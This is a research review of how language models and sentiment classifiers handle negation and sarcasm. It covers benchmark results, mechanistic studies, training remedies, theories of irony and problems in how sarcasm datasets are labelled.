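For *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) edited real test sentences instead of building new ones from templates. GPT-4o made one small change to each sentence, such as a spelling mistake, a passive verb or a negation. The negations included "not", "none", "seldom", affixes, as in "fearless", and double negatives such as "not unafraid". Human annotators checked that each edit was correct and fluent. They then labelled the edited sentence without seeing the original label, and the researchers dropped any sentences labelled neutral.

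The researchers compared each model's answers before and after the edit. Their score, U, is the percentage of pairs in which the model was right about one version and wrong about the other:

U = (100 / N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

N is the number of pairs, oᵢ is 1 if the model labels the original sentence i correctly and 0 if not, and mᵢ is defined the same way for the edited sentence. If a model labels only the original correctly in 12 of 100 pairs and only the edited version correctly in 4, U is 16. The score measures instability, not error, so a model that got both versions of every sentence wrong would have a perfect score of 0.

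On film-review sentences, negation produced these scores:

| Model | U for negation |
|---|---|
| BERT | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 | 20.8 |
| T5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.7 |

BERT, GPT-2 and T5 are small models that the researchers fine-tuned on film reviews, while the other five are LLMs that received only an instruction. The LLMs were somewhat more stable, but with about 100 pairs, the difference between BERT and GPT-5 is about six sentences. Their 95% intervals overlap widely (15.6 to 32.3 for BERT and 10.5 to 25.4 for GPT-5). These results are too imprecise to rank the models.

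The contrast with other kinds of edit is much clearer. GPT-5 scored 0 for spelling mistakes and averaged 3.6 over all 17 kinds of edit. Averaged over the eight models, negation had the highest score of any edit, 19.1, followed by added evaluative words at 14.1. When Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 in the prompt that the sentence had been edited to contain a negation, its score for negated sentiment did not change.

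Part of this instability probably arises because the sentiment of some sentences is ambiguous. The researchers' guide for annotators includes a reviewer's remark that a film is "not the ultimate" gangster movie, and describes the remark's sentiment as vague but more negative than positive. A model's label for such a sentence can differ from the annotators' label even if the model accounts for "not".

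All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Messerschmidt and *From TF-IDF to Transformers* reported similar trouble with double or complex negation, but the latter reported it for trained classifiers, not the newest LLMs. A 2026 test of negation in question answering does include newer models.

### How negation works inside a language model

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to the second question. The pairs came from six existing benchmarks of factual knowledge, logical reasoning and questions about images. When a model answered the original question correctly, the researchers checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated question, which would always be wrong,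 and counted how often this happened.

The models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71% of these cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 39.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. Averaged over the six open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer, even though knowing the answer well should make it easier to avoid.

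To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the attention heads of Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google. An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from one position in the text to another. One head placed 36.3% of its attention on the words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain". When the question contained a negation and the model answered correctly, this share fell to 8.6%. When the model wrongly repeated the original answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Negation had an effect in both cases, but in the failures the effect was too weak to change the answer. When the researchers doubled the changes that negation caused in selected neurons, repetition in these failed cases fell from 100% to 58.6%.

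*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used different prompts and mostly different models, and also found that models register a "not" even when their answers don't reflect it. The study's 648 pairs of prompts included unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each prompt, the researchers compared a model's scores for two possible next words, one correct with the negation and one correct without it. Six open models chose the right word for 92 to 97% of the prompts without negation, but for only 45 to 58% of those with it.

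Zhou and colleagues then measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the negation shifts a model's preference in the right direction, whether or not the shift is large enough to make the answer correct. For example, a model might prefer "bird" to "dog" by 20 to 1 for an animal that can fly, and by 3 to 1 for an animal that cannot. The second answer is wrong, but the negation has shifted the model's preference toward "dog". Sensitivity was between 95 and 98% for all six models.

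The wrong answers came from the later layers, where some attention heads promote words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird", regardless of the negation. When the researchers stopped the later heads from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers tried every possible starting layer and reported the best result. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so these word associations explain only part of the problem.

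The two studies differ on how a model arrives at a correct answer. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that suppresses the original answer and promotes a preferred alternative, which works badly when that alternative is itself the answer to avoid. Zhou and colleagues found signs of suppression in just over 30% of their examples. In more than 80%, they found that the middle layers build a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". In both accounts, a strong association sometimes overrides the negation.

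Neither study tested sentiment, and their error rates do not apply to it. People seldom ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", whereas phrases like "not good" are common. A model also has to find a new answer to the question about Spain, while a sentiment classifier only has to choose between two or three labels. In FLUKE, GPT-5's instability score for negation varied widely by task, from 7.0 on mathematics problems to 16.7 on sentiment and 25.0 on spotting contradictions in a conversation.

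Negation may well compete with association in sentiment analysis too. In "I don't think this clinic is disgusting", the negation would have to outweigh the strong association between "disgusting" and a negative label. If so, models should make more mistakes with "disgusting" than with a milder word such as "poor". A behavioural test could check this by changing only the strength of the evaluative word.

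### Training remedies, their gains and their costs

If ordinary training data does little to teach models about negation, extra training can help. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained models to predict from one sentence whether the next contained a negation cue. After "The room was extremely hot and crowded", for example, the next sentence might contain the cue "uncomfortable". This task needs no human labels, because a program can find the cues with a word list. Their dataset, NegCue, has over 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia and covers 214 cues: 167 words with affixes, such as "unable", 36 single words, such as "not", and 11 phrases, such as "no longer".

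Tan and Blanco then tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations. The table shows how RoBERTa's accuracy depended on the extra training.

| Extra training | Accuracy on CondaQA |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1% |
| Ordinary next-sentence task, without negation | 63.9% |
| "not", "n't" and "never" only (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) | 67.3% |
| NegCue, single words | 65.2% |
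| NegCue, phrases | 65.4% |
| NegCue, affixes | 68.0% |
| NegCue, all three types | 65.3% |

The best version gained 13.9 points, but ordinary next-sentence training produced a gain of 9.8, so at most about four points came from the focus on negation. Ordinary training lowered the other models' accuracy on CondaQA, so it cannot explain their gains. More varied training did not clearly help. Training on all three types did worse than training on affixes alone, and the best result was only 0.7 points above the 2025 version with three cues.

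LLMs gained less on CondaQA. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters rose from 58.9% to 59.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and fell from 54.6% to 53.3% on the rarest quarter of cues. The effect of the training varied by model and task. On a test of logical inference with negation, it raised Llama's accuracy from 53.4% to 64.4% but lowered RoBERTa's from 64.4% to 61.7%.

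To address the weakness they had found, Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to move away from its original answer for each negated question, and to move further the more confident it had been. They trained it on one of their six benchmarks and tested it on all six. They also tried three standard methods. The table shows the results on new questions from the training benchmark. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that were of the right type, such as a city, and "variety" is the share of answers other than the most frequent one in each category.

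| Training method | Changed answer | Right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Confidence-based training | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuning on a correct alternative answer | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Penalising the original answer | 100.0% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
| Contrasting preferred and rejected answers | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% |

All four methods did well in the first column, but ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to give the same few answers to almost everything. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on contrasting pairs of answers, made the model avoid the original answer, often by giving the wrong kind of answer. The confidence-based method avoided both problems. It also raised the share of changed answers on the other five benchmarks from 46.9% to 85.0%, while the average score on four tests of general ability fell from 78.0% to 77.7%.

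These gains are all in question answering or logical inference, but Barnes and colleagues tested a remedy on sentiment. They used a film-review dataset that labels phrases as well as whole sentences, so a model can be trained on separate labels for "good" and "not good". They trained one version of BERT on 8,544 labelled sentences and another on 155,019 labelled phrases, then tested both on the sentences that all four classifiers had got wrong.

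Accuracy rose from 23.9% to 38.6% on sentences with negation, and from 13.9% to 31.9% on those with amplifiers. This comparison exaggerates the benefit because the version trained on whole sentences had, by definition, failed on every film-review sentence in the test, so no other version could do worse on those. On the ordinary film-review test set, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 55.1%.

Phrase labels are also expensive, because people have to judge many parts of every sentence. They did not help with every kind of sentence. With them, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 24.4% on sentences with polarity shifters, or about four sentences, and from 20.8% to 18.8% on ironic sentences, or about one. Phrase labels show a model how the words of a sentence combine, but the words of an ironic sentence may combine into praise that the writer does not mean.

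## Sarcasm and irony: what they mean and what they do to a sentiment score

"Great, another Monday" contains no negation, and its only evaluative word is positive. Handling negation perfectly would therefore not help a classifier label the post negative. Readers recognise the complaint because they know that people tend to dislike Mondays.

### Verbal irony, sarcasm and situational irony

Verbal irony conveys an attitude at odds with the literal meaning of the words. Sarcasm is verbal irony that criticises or mocks a target. Saying "Lovely weather" to a friend while you are both caught in a downpour is ironic, while saying "Nice parking" to a driver who has taken up two spaces is sarcastic. Datasets seldom separate the two. Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Verbal Irony*, collected tweets tagged #irony, #sarcasm or #sarcastic and treated them alike, because they could not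 assume that Twitter users draw the distinction.

Situational irony is irony in events, such as a fire station burning down. Someone who reports the fire means what they write, so a classifier can treat the report as literal. Verbal and situational irony are both called "irony", which causes trouble for researchers who collect examples by hashtag. Maynard and Greenwood (2014), in *Who cares about sarcastic tweets?*, read 257 tweets tagged #irony and found clear verbal irony in only two. About a quarter described an ironic situation, and nearly all the others referred to something outside the tweet, as in "That was pure irony."

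The linguist Rachel Giora has described irony as indirect negation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Irony*. Ordinary negation uses a cue such as "not", and the structure of the sentence limits the cue's scope, but irony needs no cue. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (Moores and Mago, 2022) gives the example of "Way to go, Slugger", which is praise after a home run and mockery after a strikeout. Tone of voice may not be a dependable signal in speech either, since some linguists argue that there is no identifiable ironic tone. Readers have to infer irony from a mismatch between the words and what they know about the situation or the writer.

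### Three accounts of verbal irony

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that an ironic speaker says something obviously false to convey its opposite. People normally follow the rule "do not say what you believe to be false", so when someone openly breaks it, listeners look for another meaning. On this account, "Great, another Monday" would mean that another Monday is bad. A classifier that recognised such a post as ironic could reverse its score, but many ironic remarks have no suitable opposite. After a dreadful meal, someone might ask, "Shall we book a table for next week?" A question cannot be false, and it is unclear what its opposite would be.

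Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed that an ironic speaker echoes a thought to mock it. "Great, another Monday" might echo the idea that people should welcome a new working week, and the question about booking echoes the hope that the restaurant would be good. On this account, people perceive irony only when there is something to echo. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, examined this prediction with a reading test and concluded that the opposite-meaning theory was inadequate, though Sperber was testing his own theory. Critics object that the source of the echo is often vague, since nobody needs to have called Mondays great. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, still maintained that all verbal irony is echoic. They allow the echoed thought to be unspoken, so their theory covers more cases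 but is harder to refute.

Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, argued that an ironic speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgement talking to an audience that doesn't know better, and expects the real audience to see through the act. The writer of the Monday post would be playing an absurdly keen employee. The theory works well for parody, which has a recognisable character, but people can mock the idea that Mondays are fun without acting anyone out. Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, notes that some researchers consider echo and pretence indistinguishable and that others have combined them. In both accounts the writer mocks a thought or the kind of person who would hold it, and this attitude need not be the opposite of the literal words.

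### Why reversing the score is not a general solution

In VADER's word list, "great" has a rating of 3.1, and the other two words of "Great, another Monday" have none. The compound score is therefore:

3.1 / √(3.1² + 15) = 3.1 / 4.96 = +0.62

Reversing the score gives −0.62, which is correctly negative but too strong. "The food is horrible" scores only −0.54, so a weary remark about Monday would count as harsher than a complaint about a horrible meal. Sarcastic writers tend to choose emphatic words, and more emphatic false praise gets a more negative score when reversed.

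Other ironic posts contain no praise to reverse. Ghosh and colleagues collected a tweet that reads "made 174 this month ... I'm gonna buy a yacht!" Readers understood it as a complaint about being poor, but it contains no evaluative word, so a word-list program scores it 0, and reversing 0 changes nothing. Moores and Mago's example is the retort "and I am the king of Egypt", which expresses disbelief in neutral words. They report that some studies exclude such cases from automatic detection.

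Reversing the score of a sarcastic tweet can also make a correct score wrong. Maynard and Greenwood quote a tweet whose author is "not happy" about waking at 5:15 and adds #greatstart and #sarcasm. The sarcasm applies only to #greatstart. VADER would correctly label this tweet negative, because "not" comes directly before "happy" and the program ignores hashtags. A researcher who then reversed the score would mislabel the tweet as positive. Sarcasm has a scope, as negation does, but no grammatical cue shows where it starts.

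Finally, people can use negative words ironically as praise. In Moores and Mago's example, a player who loses a match tells the winner they are "horrible at this game". Reversing the score gives the right sign here, but treating all sarcasm as criticism gives the wrong one.

Ghosh and colleagues tested how readers interpret irony. For each of 1,000 ironic tweets, they asked five paid online workers to write down what the author meant. Other workers checked these rewordings and rejected 5%, leaving 4,762. A program then sorted them by type.

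| Type of rewording | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | "great" → "terrible" | 40.0% |
| Plain negation | "is great" → "is not great" | 29.1% |
| Opposite or negation, with weaker wording | "I love it" → "I don't like it" | 16.3% |
| Opposite phrase or inference | "I'm gonna buy a yacht" → "I am so poor" | 6.5% |
| Question turned into a statement | "don't you love fighting?" → "I hate fighting" | 6.0% |
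| Wish | "glad you relayed this news" → "I wish you hadn't" | 1.7% |

Only the first type, which accounts for 40% of the rewordings, is close to a full reversal. That figure may be too high, because the instructions defined irony as expressing "especially the opposite of the literal meaning", which probably encouraged workers to look for opposites. Workers also reworded the same tweet differently. When a tweet called someone's pictures of dead animals "so flattering", one worker changed this to "so gross" and another to "not flattering". All five workers chose the same type of rewording for only 17% of the tweets. Readers who agree that a post is ironic may therefore still disagree about how negative it is, and no single formula can match them all.

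VADER's one small allowance for sarcasm is the phrase "yeah right", which Hutto and colleagues included among seven hand-coded phrases and rated −2. But the code checks for these phrases only near a rated word that is at least the fourth word of the post. In "Yeah right, the service was great", the phrase is too far from "great" to affect it, so the post gets a positive score. A longer list of phrases would not help with "Great, another Monday", because people also write those words, or very similar ones, sincerely.

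### A positive phrase beside a negative situation

Many sarcastic tweets pair a positive phrase with an unpleasant situation, as in "I love waiting forever for the doctor". A sentiment classifier may detect only the praise in such a post, because phrases such as "waiting forever" and "waking up early" express no opinion, even though they describe things most people dislike. In *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013) therefore built a program that learns lists of unpleasant situations from tweets.

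The program started with 35,000 tweets tagged #sarcasm or #sarcastic, 140,000 other tweets and a single positive word, "love". It collected the short verb phrases that followed "love" in the sarcastic tweets and gave each one a score:

score = sarcastic tweets in which the phrase follows a positive phrase / all tweets in which it does

If "being ignored" followed "love" in 50 tweets, 45 of them sarcastic, its score would be 0.90. In each round, the program kept up to 20 phrases with a score of at least 0.80. It then used the unpleasant situations to find more positive phrases, and alternated between the two searches until it found nothing new. It finished with 239 situations and 46 positive phrases.

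Riloff and colleagues tested several rules on 3,000 tweets, 693 of which human annotators had judged sarcastic. The table shows how well each rule identified the sarcastic ones.

| Rule for calling a tweet sarcastic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a positive word from a standard list | 34% | 77% |
| A positive word comes shortly before a negative word from the same list | 40% | 9% |
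| A learned positive verb phrase comes shortly before a learned situation | 70% | 9% |
| The same, or a phrase such as "is great" near a learned situation | 63% | 13% |
| A trained classifier using single words and word pairs | 64% | 39% |
| Either of the last two | 62% | 44% |

The second and third rules find equally few sarcastic tweets, but the rule that uses learned situations gives far fewer false alarms than the one that uses ordinary negative words. When a tweet contains both a positive and a negative word, the author is often judging two different things, such as good food and slow service. Love for an unpleasant situation is a better sign of sarcasm, but it can be sincere. Some people do enjoy waking up early, and "I love working there" was a false alarm because the program had learned "working" as an unpleasant situation.

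Many ironic tweets state only half of the contrast, which is a more basic cause of the low recall than the length of the lists. Ghosh and colleagues had two experts check their 1,000 ironic tweets, and one half was missing in 61.3% of them, as in "You are such a nice friend!!!" To recognize the irony, the reader has to know what the friend did, and a longer list of situations cannot supply this.

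### Markers of irony on Twitter and Reddit

Writers who expect readers to miss the irony can add a marker, such as a winking face or a word in capitals. Unlike the contrast, a marker can be removed and the post will still be ironic. In the tweets Ghosh and colleagues studied, markers were about twice as common when one half of the contrast was missing (21%) as when both halves were present (10%), so writers seem to add them where readers need more help.

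Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *With 1 follower I must be AWESOME :P*, studied irony markers in 350,000 tweets and 50,000 Reddit posts. Half the posts in each collection had been labelled ironic by their writers, with a hashtag such as #irony on Twitter or "/s" on Reddit. The table gives the share of posts containing each marker.

| Marker | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbole (strongly evaluative words) | 45% | 43% |
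| Interjections, such as "yay" or "wow" | 22% | 32% |
| Exclamation marks | 2% | 19% |
| Rhetorical questions | 1% | 15% |
| Words in capitals | 3% | 10% |
| Tag questions, such as "isn't it?" | 2% | 8% |
| Emoticons | 3% | 0.1% |

The differences partly reflect length rather than custom, because the Reddit posts all had at least two sentences, which left more room for markers. Common markers are also not always informative. Ghosh and Muresan trained a classifier to recognise irony from the markers alone, then removed one type at a time. On Twitter, removing typographic markers such as emoji, emoticons and capitals reduced precision on ironic tweets from 67% to 57%. On Reddit, removing them made almost no difference, while removing interjections, tag questions and exclamation marks lowered F1 from 0.58 to 0.53. A detector tuned to the markers of one site may therefore work poorly on the other.

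Several of these markers make VADER's error larger. The program treats capitals and exclamation marks as signs of stronger feeling, so "GREAT, another Monday!!!" scores +0.77 instead of +0.62, even though the writer may have added them to make the sarcasm obvious.

### How much sarcasm lowers accuracy

In 2014, the organisers of SemEval, a series of public competitions in language processing, tested sentiment classifiers separately on sarcastic tweets. *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues, 2014) describes how teams trained classifiers on ordinary tweets and then labelled a mixture of test posts without knowing their sources. The mixture included 1,853 ordinary tweets, 1,142 sentences from the blogging site LiveJournal and only 86 tweets tagged #sarcasm. The score was the average of F1 on positive posts and F1 on negative posts, multiplied by 100.

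The four submissions that did best on ordinary tweets scored between 69.9 and 71.0 on them but between 46.7 and 58.2 on sarcastic ones, with each losing 12 to 23 points. They scored 69.4 to 74.8 on LiveJournal text, so an unfamiliar kind of text did not by itself cause such a drop.

The sarcastic test set has only 86 tweets, too few to give a precise figure. For an accuracy of 50 to 60%, the margin of error would be about ten points either way. Agreement between teams does not remove this uncertainty, because they all labelled the same tweets.

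The annotators' labels may also be wrong. The annotators saw the tweets without the #sarcasm hashtag and had to decide for themselves whether each was sarcastic. They labelled 33 of the 86 tweets positive, 40 negative and 13 neutral. Maynard and Greenwood, who annotated 134 tweets with the hashtag, found only 6 positive sentences among the 68 that expressed an opinion. The annotators may therefore have missed sarcasm in some of the 33 tweets they labelled positive, and a classifier that correctly labelled those tweets negative could be marked wrong.

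Maynard and Greenwood studied how much identifying sarcastic tweets would help sentiment classification. They ran a lexicon-based program on their 134 tweets, first in its usual form and then with rules triggered by hashtags such as #sarcasm. The simplest rule changed positive or neutral results to negative and left negative results alone. Other rules used the sentiment of neighbouring hashtags to work out what the sarcasm applied to. This required the program to split hashtags into words, and it wrongly split "#greatstart" into "greats" and "tart".

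Among sentences that the program had correctly recognised as opinions, the share with the right polarity rose from 27% (12 of 44) to 77% (34 of 44). The gain is large, but simply labelling every opinionated sentence negative would have done better, with 91% right, because 62 of the 68 were negative. The result shows the value of knowing that a tweet is sarcastic more than the value of the particular rules, and in ordinary use a program seldom has a hashtag that marks the sarcasm.

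Sarcasm seemed easy for programs to score in a larger competition. *SemEval-2015 Task 11* (Ghosh, Li and colleagues, 2015) gave 15 teams 8,000 training tweets and 4,000 test tweets, chosen to include a lot of sarcasm, irony and metaphor. Crowd workers had scored the intended meaning of each tweet from −5 to +5, and the teams' programs had to predict these scores. The table shows the results of the winning team, from Concordia University. Cosine similarity is 1 when a program's scores are exactly proportional to the human ones. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the two sets of scores, so lower is better.

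| Type of tweet | Test tweets | Mean human score | Cosine similarity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1,200 | −2.02 | 0.892 | 1.023 |
| Irony | 800 | −1.87 | 0.904 | 0.779 |
| Metaphor | 800 | −0.77 | 0.655 | 3.155 |
| Other | 1,200 | −0.26 | 0.584 | 3.411 |

The program did much better on sarcasm and irony than on ordinary tweets, the reverse of the 2014 result. One reason is that three quarters of the training tweets came from searches for sarcasm or irony, and the organisers left in hashtags such as #sarcasm. Another is that the human scores for sarcastic tweets were close together. Suppose they averaged −2 with a standard deviation of 1. A program that output −2 for every tweet would have a cosine similarity of 2 / √(2² + 1²) = 0.894 and a mean squared error of 1, almost exactly the winning results. The organisers did not publish the standard deviation, so this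 is only an illustration, but it shows that a program could score well on sarcastic tweets without working out what any of them meant.

The results of a team from Copenhagen also suggest that assuming tweets are critical helps with a collection full of sarcasm but causes errors in a more ordinary one. One of its programs had the highest cosine similarity on the "other" tweets, 0.612, but scored −0.148 on sarcasm. Its two other programs reached about 0.90 on sarcasm but only about 0.22 on the "other" tweets.

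Most programs in these competitions relied on word lists and word counts, so their scores do not show how well current models perform. But in 2026 sarcasm was still difficult for the trained models in *From TF-IDF to Transformers* and for the LLMs that Messerschmidt compared with human readers.

### How common sarcasm is in ordinary posts

Estimates of how common sarcasm is online depend heavily on the sample and the definition. In a study by Riloff and colleagues, annotators judged 29 of 1,600 random tweets without a sarcasm hashtag (1.8%) to be sarcastic. This is probably an underestimate for Twitter, because the annotators counted a tweet only if its sarcasm was clear without the preceding conversation. Maynard and Greenwood found 91 sarcastic sentences in a random sample of 400 tweets from an existing research collection, and many of these sentences had no marker. If no tweet contained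 more than one, 23% of the tweets were sarcastic. They counted a sentence as sarcastic only if the writer meant the opposite of what it said, so a looser definition does not obviously explain the higher figure.

Sarcasm is also more common on some subjects than others. Riloff and colleagues cite a study of Dutch tweets that found it especially often in posts about school, homework, the weather, public transport, the church and the dentist. Ghosh and Muresan found that ironic Reddit posts about politics and religion used more hyperbole, rhetorical questions and exclamation marks than those about technology and sport. A site-wide average may therefore be a poor guide to the posts in a particular study.

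Even a low rate of sarcasm can distort an estimate of opinion if sincere praise is rare. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 posts about a rail company, of which 40 are sincere praise and 18 are sarcastic praise, matching the 1.8% rate that Riloff and colleagues found. A classifier that labels all the sarcastic praise as positive but makes no other mistakes is 98.2% accurate. However, it counts 58 positive posts instead of 40, overstating the amount of praise by 45%.

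## How well sarcasm can be detected, and who decides what is sarcastic

If a program could reliably pick out sarcastic posts, researchers could set them aside before measuring sentiment. Published F1 scores for sarcasm detection range from below 0.3 to almost 0.9. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers decided which posts were sarcastic.

### Four ways to label sarcasm

The easiest way to find examples of sarcasm is by hashtag. Researchers collect tweets tagged #sarcasm, #sarcastic, #irony or #not, delete the tag and use the remaining text as sarcastic examples. Moores and Mago report that researchers generally take sincere examples from tweets with tags such as #happy, #blessed or #angry. *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (Kader, Nujat and colleagues, 2022) found that Twitter was by far the most popular source of such data.

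Collecting examples by hashtag favours sarcasm that the writer thought readers might miss without a label. It also mislabels some posts as sarcastic. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) gives the example "#sarcasm annoys me!", which is about sarcasm but is not sarcastic. Many people never tag their sarcasm, so some of it ends up among the examples labelled "sincere".

Reddit users can mark a comment as sarcastic with "/s", which works like a hashtag. Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) used this marker to build the SARC corpus, described in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*. The survey *Was that Sarcasm?* (2024) reports that SARC contains 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017, of which 1.34 million (0.25%) are marked as sarcastic. SARC includes only comments from people who had used "/s" before and so presumably knew what it meant.

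The survey gives SARC a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 2%. Very few comments are marked as sarcastic. If 2% of the unmarked comments are sarcastic, there are more than ten million of them, about eight times as many as the marked ones.

Many SARC comments also make no sense without the image or article under discussion. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for LLMs, kept only examples with at least 100 characters and a reply, so that readers could understand the comments on their own. This left 679 of the 64,666 examples in SARC's balanced test set.

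Another method is to have outside annotators read strangers' posts and decide which are sarcastic. Riloff and colleagues did this with tweets after removing the hashtags. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 1,832 of these tweets, including 831 that originally had a sarcasm tag. The annotators had judged 486 of the 831 (58%) not sarcastic. The annotators may have missed the sarcasm, or the writers may have used the tag for something else, but the labels don't show which.

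Annotators' backgrounds also affect what they label as sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy cite a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled. Annotators disagreed more between the two nationalities than within either, and the Indian annotators disagreed with each other more than the Americans did.

Oprea and Magdy built their own dataset, iSarcasm, by asking Twitter users to label their own tweets. Each user submitted one sarcastic and three sincere tweets that they had already posted, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and reworded it without the sarcasm. A linguist rejected tweets with unclear explanations. After this and other quality checks, 777 of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets remained, along with 3,707 sincere ones.

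One of the sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm thanks a novelist for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. Its writer explained that the novelist had berated them at the event, which no outside annotator could have known. None of the tweets in iSarcasm had a sarcasm hashtag, so a hashtag search would have missed them all.

Writers' own labels are selective in a different way. The participants chose which tweets to submit and may have preferred clear or memorable ones. Of these participants, 97% lived in the UK or the US and over 72% were under 35. A 2022 competition, iSarcasmEval, also used writers' labels. One team's paper, *IISERB Brains at SemEval 2022 Task 6* (2022), reports 867 sarcastic tweets among the 3,468 English ones that the organisers supplied.

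### How far scores fell on tweets labelled by their writers

Oprea and Magdy used iSarcasm to test detectors that had set the best scores on older datasets. All four detectors in the table are neural networks, but none is a transformer.

| Detector | Older dataset | Source of its labels | F1 on older dataset | F1 on iSarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIARN | Ptáček | Hashtags | 0.874 | 0.364 |
| SIARN | Riloff | Annotators | 0.741 | 0.342 |
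| 3CNN | SARC (balanced) | "/s" | 0.675 | 0.286 |
| Dense-LSTM | SemEval-2018 | Annotators | 0.666 | 0.318 |

The F1 score fell partly because only 87 of the 459 tweets in the iSarcasm test set are sarcastic, and F1 tends to be lower when the class being detected is rare. MIARN found 79% of the sarcastic tweets but also flagged about 60% of the sincere ones. With equal numbers of each, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.66 instead of 0.36.

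That would still be a poor result, because a program that labelled every tweet sarcastic would score 0.67 on such a balanced set. On the actual iSarcasm test set, the same program scores 0.32, level with Dense-LSTM and better than 3CNN. These detectors were therefore close to useless on sarcasm that its writers had not flagged.

Three outside annotators also labelled the test tweets, and their majority labels had an F1 of 0.616 against the writers' labels. By majority vote, they missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets and labelled 50 of the 372 sincere ones as sarcastic. They did much better than the detectors, but 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were sincere.

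Transformers have since improved on these scores. Yi, Xia and Long (2025), in *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on part of iSarcasmEval and got an F1 of 0.78 on the rest. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because it appears to average the scores for ironic and sincere tweets, and sincere tweets are easier to classify.

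RoBERTa did not transfer well between iSarcasmEval and SemEval-2018. When Yi and colleagues trained it on one and tested it on the other, it scored 0.43 in one direction and 0.55 in the other. It scored between 0.70 and 0.79 when they did the same with three datasets that came from one debate forum and had the same annotators. A detector seems to learn patterns specific to a website and a group of annotators, along with any general signs of sarcasm.

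### SemEval-2018 Task 3

The best-known competition in irony detection took place in 2018. The organisers collected tweets with the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm and #not, and three students labelled 4,618 of them. The organisers then removed the hashtags. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *NIHRIO at SemEval-2018 Task 3*, describe the two tasks from a participant's point of view. One was to separate ironic tweets from the rest. The other used four classes:

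- no irony
- verbal irony with a contrast in polarity, as in "I really love this year's summer; weeks and weeks of awful weather"
- other verbal irony
- situational irony

Chuhan Wu and colleagues reached the best F1 on the simpler task, 0.705, by averaging ten versions of Dense-LSTM. Calling every test tweet ironic would have scored 0.57. Vu and colleagues came fifth of 44 teams with 0.648.

Their program's F1 was 0.76 for tweets without irony, 0.61 for irony with a contrast, 0.32 for other verbal irony and 0.09 for situational irony, where it recognised only 3 of the 62 tweets. Contrast between a positive and a negative phrase is visible in the text, and it was also by far the most common type of irony in the training data.

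Removing the hashtags made the task much harder. When Vu and colleagues trained on data that still contained them, one of their networks reached an F1 of about 0.92 in cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training data. They write that a tweet saying "thanks for the spoiler!!!!" and ending in #not is probably not ironic without the tag. Many readers would still find it ironic, since few people are grateful for spoilers.

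### The thread and the writer's past posts

Some posts cannot be classified from their text alone, however good the detector is. Yi and colleagues quote one from iSarcasmEval, "I see that your team played well today!", which readers can recognise as ironic only if they know that the team lost.

Yi and colleagues also used a Reddit dataset from 2014 in which three students labelled each sentence. The dataset showed that the same sentence can be ironic or sincere depending on its context. After fine-tuning, BERT, RoBERTa and another transformer scored 0.60 to 0.65 on this dataset, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 on the other five datasets. Missing context is a likely reason, though the dataset is also fairly small and only 27% of its examples are ironic.

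A writer's past posts can supply some of the missing context. Someone who has complained about the same railway line for a year is probably being sarcastic when they post "Love this line". In 2015 David Bamman and Noah Smith gave a detector hand-picked information from each writer's earlier tweets. Later researchers trained networks to summarise a writer's whole history as a list of numbers. According to Oprea and Magdy, the best published results on SARC at the time came from a detector that used information about the writer as well as the text.

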